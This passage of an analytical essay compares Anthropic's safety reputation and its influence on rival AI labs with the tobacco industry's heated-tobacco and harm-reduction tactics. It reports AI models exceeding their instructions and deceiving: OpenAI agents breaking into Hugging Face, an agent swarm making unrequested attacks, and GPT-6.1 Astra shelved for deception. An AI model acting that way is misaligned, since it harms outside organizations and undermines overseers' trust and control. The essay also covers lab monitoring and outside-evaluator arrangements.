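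Many people outside Anthropic thought it had made exactly that commitment, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression. This doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive, but Anthropic benefited from a reputation for stricter rules than Karnofsky, the main designer of its new policy, ever thought wise. Emails and drafts from 2023 could show whether its leaders shared his view at the time and chose not to correct the public impression.

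Competitive pressure is the most convincing explanation for the rest, and Anthropic could make it more convincing by adopting promises that wouldn't put it behind its rivals. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and mandatory board approval for any model above a certain capability level. If Anthropic refused even these, it would be hard to explain the refusal by competition.

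A large lead would test Anthropic's promise more strongly, because its policy still requires it to delay when it is clearly ahead with a sufficiently powerful model. If it proceeded without a strong safety argument, it could not justify that by pointing to competition. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead, and if CA23 is right that the lead would be less than a month, the requirement to delay may never apply.

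## Whether rivals copied the entrant's caution or raced it

Rival cigarette companies in Japan copied IQOS quickly. PMI began selling it there in 2014, Japan Tobacco launched a device called Ploom TECH in March 2016, and British American Tobacco launched glo that December (Craig, Yoshimi and colleagues, 2020, *Awareness of Marketing of Heated Tobacco Products and Cigarettes*).

Japan Tobacco had a strong reason to respond to IQOS. It sold well over half of Japan's cigarettes, so most of the smokers who switched were probably its customers. But it might have launched a similar product anyway, because it had invested in Ploom, the first company of Juul's founders, in 2011 and kept the Ploom brand when the two companies parted in 2015. IQOS probably influenced the timing of Japan Tobacco's product more than the idea for it.

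The companies also marketed heated tobacco in similar ways. On their websites, they called it "clean" and less harmful, and they named the tobacco sticks after cigarettes: Marlboro for PMI, Mevius for Japan Tobacco and Kent for British American Tobacco. An advertisement for heated Marlboros therefore also promotes the cigarette's name.

There is little sign that the companies competed less hard for smokers. Early in 2018, Craig and colleagues asked 4,615 Japanese adults in which of eight places, such as shops, television and billboards, they had noticed tobacco advertising in the past six months. People who used neither cigarettes nor heated tobacco had noticed cigarette advertising in an average of 1.3 places and heated tobacco advertising in 1.1. About 27% of them had seen cigarettes advertised on television, the same share as among smokers. One survey can't show whether cigarette advertising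 had fallen since 2014, and some people may have confused Marlboro cigarettes with Marlboro heated tobacco. But cigarette advertising was still reaching people who didn't smoke four years after IQOS appeared, and PMI's record market share for Marlboro in 2025 suggests that companies are still competing for smokers.

A tobacco company that copies IQOS gives smokers another way to avoid smoke. In AI, copying the entrant's product means building a model as capable as Claude. A company that does this has joined the race, and it helps only if it also copies Anthropic's precautions.

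### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and other labs followed:

| Published | Company | Months after Anthropic | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 0 | Britain was preparing a summit on AI safety |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 3 | Britain had asked the labs for their safety policies before the November summit |
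| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 8 | The Seoul summit began days later |
| February 2025 | Meta | 17 | The deadline set at Seoul was a week away |
| February 2025 | xAI (draft) | 17 | The same deadline |

The order in which the labs published their frameworks fits Anthropic's account of a race to the top, but the timing fits the summit schedule at least as well. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris, and Meta published its framework a week before it. The labs also had a common source for the idea in METR, which was promoting such policies to the whole industry and could have gone to other labs if Anthropic had never existed.

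The summits may have spread Anthropic's influence. The British government called one of the practices it wanted from companies "responsible capability scaling," which is very close to the name of Anthropic's policy. A government is also more likely to ask for something that a leading company has already shown to be possible. If Anthropic's example shaped the request, Anthropic deserves some credit even for Meta's framework. Finding out how much would require seeing early drafts of the governments' requests.

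Rivals may have copied Anthropic's exceptions as well as its rules. Six months after Anthropic widened its emergency exception in October 2024, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI could easily have thought of this itself, since every lab has the same worry. But if Anthropic gets credit for the precautions rivals adopt from it, it should also get some of the blame for the exceptions.

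The European Union and California now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so a new framework is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than it would have been in 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what the law requires, while its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which in places goes further. Voluntary copying is more likely to show up in the parts that go further.

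Anthropic has also published reports on the risks of its models and let outsiders criticize them. In February 2026 it argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. It gave METR confidential material to check this, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its claim. Inviting such a verdict is riskier for a lab than publishing its own framework, so if rivals copied the practice, it would be stronger evidence of caution. OpenAI did let METR investigate a serious security incident in August 2026, but its own agents had attacked another company, which gave it an obvious reason to do so.

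### Whether Claude hurried ChatGPT

Critics' most specific charge of racing concerns a model that Anthropic hadn't released. Karen Hao has reported that OpenAI's executives heard rumors in the fall of 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and decided to release their own within weeks. The rumors were right, since Anthropic had trained the first Claude that spring. If Hao's account is correct, Claude sped up a rival even though Anthropic held it back. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI until recently, and they would have found it hard to keep such a project secret from their former colleagues.

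The account relies on unnamed insiders, and OpenAI presented ChatGPT at the time as a research preview that would help it learn from users. Google and Meta were also possible threats, alongside Anthropic. Google had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021, and Meta had released one in August 2022.

Even if the rumors did hurry OpenAI, they probably didn't change ChatGPT's release date by much. OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT early in 2022 and released GPT-4 in March 2023. It would presumably have offered a chatbot by then, so the rumors could have brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months at most. Without the rumors, Google's rush to respond would also have come a few months later. This acceleration matters, but it is much smaller than the years of acceleration that critics attribute to the founders' earlier work at OpenAI.

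### Release dates, spending and targets

Evidence of racing since then is plentiful, but the racing is hard to attribute to Anthropic. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance." Faster tools could explain some of the change and competition the rest, but by then OpenAI was competing with Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as well as Anthropic.

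In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this pace "breakneck." Sol and Luna came out less than two weeks after Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down. A lab can release models it has already trained while slowing work on the next ones, so the launches weren't necessarily hypocritical, and release dates are a poor measure of how fast a lab's research is moving.

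Anthropic's huge orders for computing power also can't simply be added to the industry's total spending. Advanced chips are scarce, and other labs would probably have bought many of the same ones. Anthropic's effect on the total is the extra chips that manufacturers make because of its orders, plus any that rivals buy to keep up with it.

In November 2026, Elon Musk said that his company's unreleased Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months. Anthropic is clearly setting a target for at least one rival. Without Anthropic, though, Musk would be chasing OpenAI or Google, so its effect depends on how much better Claude is than the next-best model. If CA23 is right that Anthropic leads by less than a month, Musk would have had an almost equally demanding target without it.

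### How one lab's advances reach the others

Anthropic can also speed up rivals that learn its methods, even if they don't try any harder. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less compute than outsiders had usually estimated, and some of these models advanced the frontier.

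Ideas are easier to copy than data centers. Suppose Anthropic finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power, and a rival has three times as many chips. The method would have the same effect as doubling a company's chips. If the rival learned it, the rival would gain three times as much effective computing power as Anthropic did, even though Anthropic did the research.

Kaplan doesn't say how often this happens. Several labs could be making the same discoveries independently, in which case a leak from Anthropic would save the others only a little time. Chips also matter a great deal, and Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

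Anthropic seems to believe that its methods would help rivals. In the fall of 2026 it gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

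A lab would keep information about its research methods secret whether it wanted to slow the race or win it. This secrecy makes it harder for Anthropic to spread caution, because outsiders and rival labs can't check the evidence behind METR's conclusions. The more a company's safety evidence reveals about its research methods, the harder it is to share that evidence without giving away the methods.

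### The labs start talking about slowing down

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said the industry might have to pace AI development so society had time to prepare for new capabilities.

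More than 1,200 employees of leading labs then signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier," which Fortune (2026) covered in late July. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also lists OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, among the signers. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company and said its recent research on self-improving AI pointed to the same need.

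OpenAI went further in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models for two weeks. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the system flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff couldn't rule it out within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity.

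OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Neither reason had anything to do with Anthropic's example. OpenAI was applying the "Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which evidently influenced the decision. Anthropic may still have had some indirect influence, because it was the first to publish this kind of policy.

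### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

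Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would first give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check the lab's training and report incidents. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries, above all China. Labs would keep training new models throughout. He thought democratic countries could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

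Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Rivals replied within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times:

| Time on September 12 (Eastern) | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei | Publishes the essay |
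| 11 a.m. | Musk, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman, OpenAI | Agrees that "we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Calls the direction correct, but says the details need work |

Musk's reply was the most surprising, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, and he quoted the essay when he changed his position. Altman's reply is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence, since he had already suggested in July that pacing might be necessary.

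They all also had political reasons to agree. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire public warning, midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing safety might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government.

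Anthropic's proposal on evaluators is the best evidence of copying, because it was specific, Anthropic adopted it first and it got a direct response. Altman called it a "great idea" and said on social media that OpenAI would do the same. He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. His promise is weaker evidence than actual access would be, but if OpenAI's evaluators get the same access as Anthropic's, it will be hard to argue that the race to the top never works.

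### What has happened since

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei then published a second essay, which proposed five principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic was taking toward them. He still thought a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

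In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks this is a poor trade if Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. He likes Amodei's story of recruits telling other companies why they chose Anthropic, but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about a safety practice, which could mislead rivals about what matters to recruits. The practice could still spread, but it might stop if rivals noticed that it didn't win them many researchers.

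OpenAI sometimes took the lead. In November it published its models' scores for predicting text, which Zarkesh called an olive branch. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. He linked to Amodei's September essay when he mentioned that need. He also proposed that each lab promise not to pass certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return.

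In this exchange, Anthropic and OpenAI influenced each other, Anthropic through its essay and OpenAI through its disclosure. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI at the time for sharing more than Anthropic had. If labs compete to be more open, the race to the top can continue without Anthropic in the lead.

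The measure covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, which labs use to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could stay below the limit and still make its models far more capable, much as cigarette makers lowered their tar ratings without reducing what smokers inhaled. Kaplan supports using shared measures but says this one has drawbacks that a complete system would have to address.

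Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's direction but did not commit to any particular step. Within two months, Musk was predicting how soon his next model would overtake Anthropic's.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Saachi Jain, it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. The model was also expected to be much better at working without human help, which would have made both faults more dangerous.

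Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI's decision to scrap the model came the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's existence therefore made this act of caution more damaging to OpenAI, because disappointed customers had a good alternative. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as hype, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to safety worries.

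OpenAI's own troubles explain the decision better than Amodei's essay, which came out 16 days earlier. OpenAI had started demanding stronger evidence of good behavior in August, after the Hugging Face breach, and more reports of its agents attacking outside organizations had followed. On the day it confirmed the decision, it also published a paper on training safety. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Work on the paper seems to have begun well before September 12.

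The essay may have made the decision easier. Altman had just publicly endorsed pacing, and releasing a model that had failed alignment tests would have embarrassed him. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and that model had serious problems too. Jackson describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Either GPT-6.1 was considerably worse than Astra, or OpenAI had raised its standards during the month. If it raised them after September 12, Amodei's influence is more plausible.

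Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause in February 2026, yet OpenAI paused training that August and withheld a finished model in September. If rivals mostly followed Anthropic's example, they should have become less willing to pause. This suggests that OpenAI's own accidents influenced it more than Anthropic's policies did, but the evidence covers only one rival in one year, and Anthropic had started calling for the whole industry to slow down by the time OpenAI withheld the model.

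The shelving slowed OpenAI down only a little. The company said it would build future versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, said stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. The delay, though short, was useful if the extra weeks went into fixing the deception.

### What data could separate copying from racing

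A rival can copy the entrant's caution and race it at the same time, and one effect can hide the other. Suppose a lab tests each new model for 60 days. It adds 10 days by copying a practice from Anthropic, then cuts 20 because a new Claude is taking its customers. An outsider who sees testing fall from 60 days to 50 would conclude that Anthropic had only made the lab more reckless. Dated records of each decision would show both effects, and whether the lab had cut the most important tests.

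Internal documents would settle some of the disputes in this section. OpenAI's messages from the fall of 2022 could show whether executives moved ChatGPT's launch because of Claude, and what date they had planned before. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it would help to know the passing score on each alignment test and when OpenAI set it. Amodei could also name the practices he says rivals copied after losing recruits, so that someone could ask those companies when and why they adopted them.

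Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish figures on how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures. If every lab reported the same ones each month, researchers could check whether rivals put more computing power into capabilities after a strong new Claude model, or improved their oversight after Anthropic introduced a new safeguard.

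These figures still wouldn't show what the labs would have done without Anthropic. Researchers got closer to an answer in Japan because IQOS reached different regions at different times. AI labs all learn of a new Claude on the same day, but some compete with Anthropic more directly than others, for customers or for safety-minded researchers. If Anthropic spreads caution mainly through hiring, the labs that lose the most recruits to it would probably copy its practices first. If it mainly speeds up the race, the labs that lose the most customers to it would probably shorten their testing the most.

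## Whether the entrant made the industry respectable

An industry with a reputation for harm and dishonesty has trouble getting meetings with officials, working with respected scientists and hiring people who have other options. A safety brand can make all three easier. Officials who would never discuss Marlboro with a tobacco company might discuss how to test a less harmful product. A scientist who wouldn't help sell cigarettes might take the company's money to study harm reduction. The industry's opponents may also start arguing about whether to cooperate with it.

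This kind of acceptance, or legitimacy, can do good if it helps a safer product reach people or gives regulators better information, but it does harm if the industry uses it to protect the dangerous product. Lawsuits have forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, so their attempts to win acceptance are much easier to study than those of AI companies.

### Philip Morris and *Clearing the Smoke*

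In 1999 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a prestigious scientific body, how to judge tobacco products that might be less harmful. The Institute's 2001 report, *Clearing the Smoke*, influenced American tobacco regulation for years. While the cigarette companies were fighting in court over whether the FDA could regulate them, a 1999 presentation inside Philip Morris recommended working with regulators on how to measure harm reduction. In *Tobacco Company Efforts*, Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) used about 1,000 company documents to trace what happened next.

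The Institute didn't allow industry members on its committee, so Philip Morris looked for other ways to get involved. Its law firm called the study director to ask how companies could take part, and later compiled reports on the committee members' publications and sponsors. A lobbying firm suggested having a well-known scientific organization set up a parallel panel, which could later bring Philip Morris officials into the discussion. The company eventually wrote to the Institute directly and offered its scientists' expertise. In January 2000, the Institute invited Philip Morris and two rivals to share information.

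Philip Morris scientists presented their work to committee members after lawyers had edited the talks. One talk drew on a study by Peter Lee, a longtime industry consultant, to suggest that low-tar cigarettes might have reduced lung cancer somewhat. When the committee members asked for the study, Philip Morris didn't provide it. A company scientist explained internally that the paper might change considerably if the journal considering it rejected it. The journal then rejected the paper.

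R.J. Reynolds prepared to use its scientific presentation to the Institute's committee as a credential. Its media briefing for Eclipse, a cigarette that heated tobacco, mentioned the presentation, even though the Institute had specifically written that its invitation wasn't an endorsement.

A few months before the report came out, Philip Morris invited nine of the committee's members to apply for grants from its new research program. One of them, the pathologist Adi Gazdar, planned to apply, but the president of his university stopped him, noting that Philip Morris required the studies it funded to "serve relevant business needs." Two years after the report, Gazdar joined the program's scientific advisory board. Nothing in the documents shows that the invitations affected the report, but an expert who hopes for a grant has a reason not to offend the company.

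Philip Morris was pleased with the report, which one senior executive called "very good positioning for us." The company had proposed testing new products in stages, so that it could start selling them after laboratory tests and then study their users for as long as 20 years. The report also recommended testing in stages. It added that a new cigarette sold without any health claim shouldn't need approval if it was no more dangerous than existing ones, and Congress partly adopted this idea in 2009.

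But Philip Morris didn't get everything it wanted. The committee set stricter conditions for health claims than the company had proposed. It also insisted on counting a product's effect on the whole population, while Philip Morris wanted regulators to consider only the effect on the individual smoker.

Tan and colleagues say that the documents can't establish cause and effect, and that the committee might have reached the same conclusions without the companies. Staged testing is a fairly obvious idea, because cancer takes decades to develop, so nobody could finish a full study before a product went on sale. The documents are therefore good evidence that the prospect of safer cigarettes got the committee to listen to Philip Morris, but much weaker evidence that this changed the report.

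Philip Morris also used the report afterward. The Institute wanted independent experts to judge whether a product reduced exposure enough to matter. Philip Morris hired a research organization to do this and helped select its committee members, 44% of whom had documented financial ties to the tobacco industry. In an internal email, a company scientist wrote that the organization was "envisioned to represent PM's independent scientific experts."

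### PMI's foundation

PMI launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in September 2017 and pledged nearly $1 billion to it. The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had helped lead the World Health Organization's work on its tobacco treaty and once warned academics that naivety about tobacco companies was no longer excusable.

For *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023), Legg, Clift and Gilmore followed the foundation for four years and collected more than 700 items, including contracts, tax returns and articles. Under its 2018 agreement with PMI, the foundation's funding depended on its research focusing on harm reduction rather than tobacco control in general. The agreement described the foundation as "free from influence" by PMI. In 2020 the two sides changed this to "free from improper influence" and added that the foundation could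 exchange information with PMI.

The foundation's links to researchers weren't always disclosed. In 2020 a journal published nine papers on the tobacco treaty, all by the foundation's staff or grantees. The editor-in-chief and the guest editor both had financial links to the foundation that the journal hadn't disclosed, and the publisher later attached an expression of concern to all nine papers. On a platform where authors invite their own reviewers, the foundation invited one of its grantees to review its paper. The grantee praised it without declaring a conflict of interest, while the other reviewer asked for several changes.

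The foundation also won partners that, according to Legg and colleagues, PMI would have been unlikely to win directly. The *American Journal of Public Health* invited its staff to write a commentary, the University of California approved a grant from it, and an educational charity accepted its money for a children's science competition. But the World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation, and another journal canceled a special issue once its managing editor understood the connection to PMI. PMI made its last grant to the foundation in 2023, and the foundation now calls itself Global Action to End Smoking.

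Legg and colleagues neither claim that the researchers meant to help PMI nor judge whether the newer products reduce harm. Their method may make the foundation look worse than it was. They compared its activities with a list of tactics that companies have used to distort science, but the list includes things that honest organizations do, such as holding events and seeking press coverage. Some of the work they count as "safe" for the industry promotes e-cigarettes for quitting smoking, a use that the trials reviewed by Cochrane support. A comparison with a health charity that takes no tobacco money would have shown which practices were unusual, though the undisclosed conflicts of interest would look bad by any standard.

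### How e-cigarettes divided health groups

From 1994 to 2006, Philip Morris ran Project Sunrise, a plan to weaken the tobacco-control movement by exploiting its disagreements. Weishaar, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2019), in *E-Cigarettes*, describe a split in Scotland that looks much like the one the company wanted. They analyzed what 90 health organizations told the government about a proposed e-cigarette law, and interviewed 18 people from such organizations.

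One academic complained that public health was now fighting itself, when everyone used to know that the enemy was the tobacco industry. Others said the dispute had damaged friendships and taken time and research money away from proven measures such as taxes. Nobody could produce a joint statement. Yet the organizations' written positions were much closer than the interviews suggest:

| Proposal | In favor | No clear position | Against |
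|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sales to under-18s | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Restrict advertising | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Ban vaping in public places | 60% | 28% | 12% |

Scotland passed the law in 2016, with an age limit and advertising restrictions, despite health groups' disagreement over e-cigarettes. There is also little reason to think Project Sunrise caused that disagreement, since a safer product can divide an industry's opponents without any company planning it. Independent companies popularized e-cigarettes, and health groups had real grounds to disagree because the evidence was thin and the products kept changing.

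Anthropic has similarly divided people who fear AI. Carlsmith joined it, Wei Dai wouldn't even invest in it, and the Center for AI Safety has publicly condemned it. They all take the danger seriously but disagree about whether working with a lab reduces it. As in Scotland, the two sides may agree more than they seem to, since more than 1,200 lab employees have asked for the tools to slow AI down and many of the labs' critics also want a slowdown.

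### Article 5.3 and the case against exclusion

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty treats the industry as an adversary. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests," in accordance with national law. The guidelines for applying it start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. They advise officials to deal with companies openly and only as far as regulation requires, and to refuse partnerships. By July 2012 the treaty had 176 parties, not including the United States, which had signed but not ratified it.

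Critics of this approach say that it keeps out useful evidence along with the lobbying. Yach argued that nobody should shun research simply because of who paid for it. Some of the Scottish interviewees, who were more open to working with e-cigarette makers, said that hostility to tobacco companies kept colleagues from considering opposing evidence or reacting quickly to a changing market. The critics have a point about evidence, because tobacco companies funded all 11 of the safety trials of heated tobacco that Tattan-Birch and colleagues found. A regulator who ignored company research would have had no trials to use.

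Article 5.3 doesn't require officials to ignore tobacco companies' data, however. A government can make companies hand over their data and have independent scientists check it, without giving the companies a say in policy. *Clearing the Smoke* itself recommended requiring companies to disclose what is in their products. Tan and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to stop companies from presenting to expert bodies, and want the experts to be very skeptical of what they hear. The Institute of Medicine moved partway toward this in 2012. It again let tobacco companies make presentations, but its report discussed their record of deception at length.

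### Safety researchers and company money in AI

AI has no equivalent of Article 5.3, and AI companies employ or fund many of the people who study the dangers of their products. Anthropic's brand has probably done the most to make the industry acceptable through hiring. Amodei says many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices. Some of them would presumably have refused to work at a lab without that reputation. But Zarkesh's resignation letter shows that joining a lab doesn't always silence people. The brand has been less reliable at winning over officials. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of the company's limits on military use.

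*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the best-known comparison of research funding in the two industries. Abdalla and Abdalla checked which computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. The companies included OpenAI but not Anthropic, which was just starting.

| Professors | Had company funding | Had none | Unknown | Funded share, where known |
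|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Had published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Counting past jobs and graduate funding as well, 32 of the 33 ethics professors whose history was known had some financial tie to these companies. (So does Mohamed Abdalla, who once interned at Google and says so in the paper.)

The table gives little sign that companies were singling out potential critics, since professors who had published on ethics were no more likely to have company money than AI professors in general. But the share of ethics professors with company money could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, depending on how the 16 with missing data were funded. The data also come from only four elite universities, which can't represent the whole field.

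Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' money influences academics whether or not the companies intend it to, because professors who need grants will tend to propose work that funders like. They don't claim that the companies intended this influence. Proving intent would take internal documents like the tobacco industry's. They also call their analogy to tobacco imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking.

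Advisory bodies can also make companies look responsible. In 2016 Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practices with universities and nonprofits. Some members from outside the companies concluded that they had no power in it and that their presence served a "legitimating function." The human rights group Access Now later left, saying it hadn't found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes.

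Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe an article in which seventeen experts said that lawmakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had company positions that the article didn't disclose. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but still didn't list them. Casper and colleagues compare calls to wait for more evidence with the way the tobacco industry used to insist that the science was unsettled.

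None of the five undisclosed positions was at Anthropic, which says openly that the danger is serious. Anthropic would more likely influence research the way PMI's foundation did, by funding work on safer products but not on reducing sales. A lab could similarly fund research on how to build AI safely and neglect research on whether to build it. Anthropic has pledged $200 million for research on AI's effects on society, including policies for workers who lose out to automation, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *Anthropic執行長直指AI信任危機 非溝通問題* (2026). Outsiders would need to know who chooses the projects and whether researchers can publish results that embarrass the company to judge whether this money buys respectability.

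Anthropic has passed one test of outside scrutiny by letting METR publish a critical review of its risk report, whereas Philip Morris helped choose its own reviewers. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, and Anthropic decides how much of it METR can publish.

A strict version of Article 5.3 would be hard to apply to AI, because outsiders can do little critical work on systems that companies guard as trade secrets. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest laws that would force companies to give independent academics access. The conflict of interest is also narrower than in tobacco, because no AI company would profit from a catastrophe, while cigarette companies make their money from smoking, which kills people. But AI companies do profit from moving fast, so the case for keeping them out of decisions is strongest for decisions about pace.

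### What the warnings did to public trust

American opinion polls don't clearly show that Anthropic has made AI more respectable. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In Pew's survey, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI and only 9% were more excited than concerned. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a September poll in which nearly three in four people said technology companies weren't doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half said slowing AI down would be good.

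Amodei polls badly among young Americans. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% didn't trust Altman, and *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) puts the figure for Amodei at more than three in four. Amodei is less famous than Altman, and some people may distrust any executive they don't recognize, but Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who isn't a household name either, did best of the nine.

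The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for contributing to the backlash against AI, especially against data centers, as Сизов recounts in *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* (2026). Amodei replied that he had written about AI's benefits as much as its risks, and that the real problem was a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies and governments. He says in Ma's *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026) that an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would only look deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He thinks that until then, honesty about the risks does not reduce trust in the industry and may even increase it.

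The timing of the polls mostly supports him. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, when few people had heard of Anthropic. It has stayed close to half since, as the company became famous. The arrival of ChatGPT contributed to the jump in 2023. Warnings from AI leaders in general may have contributed too, but the polls can't separate the two effects.

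Public opinion of AI improved this fall. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46% of Americans favorable to AI and 45% unfavorable in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. Amodei and his main rivals had called for a slowdown in September. A single change in one poll could easily be chance. But if it was real, these calls may have reassured people, as critics of the safety brand fear.

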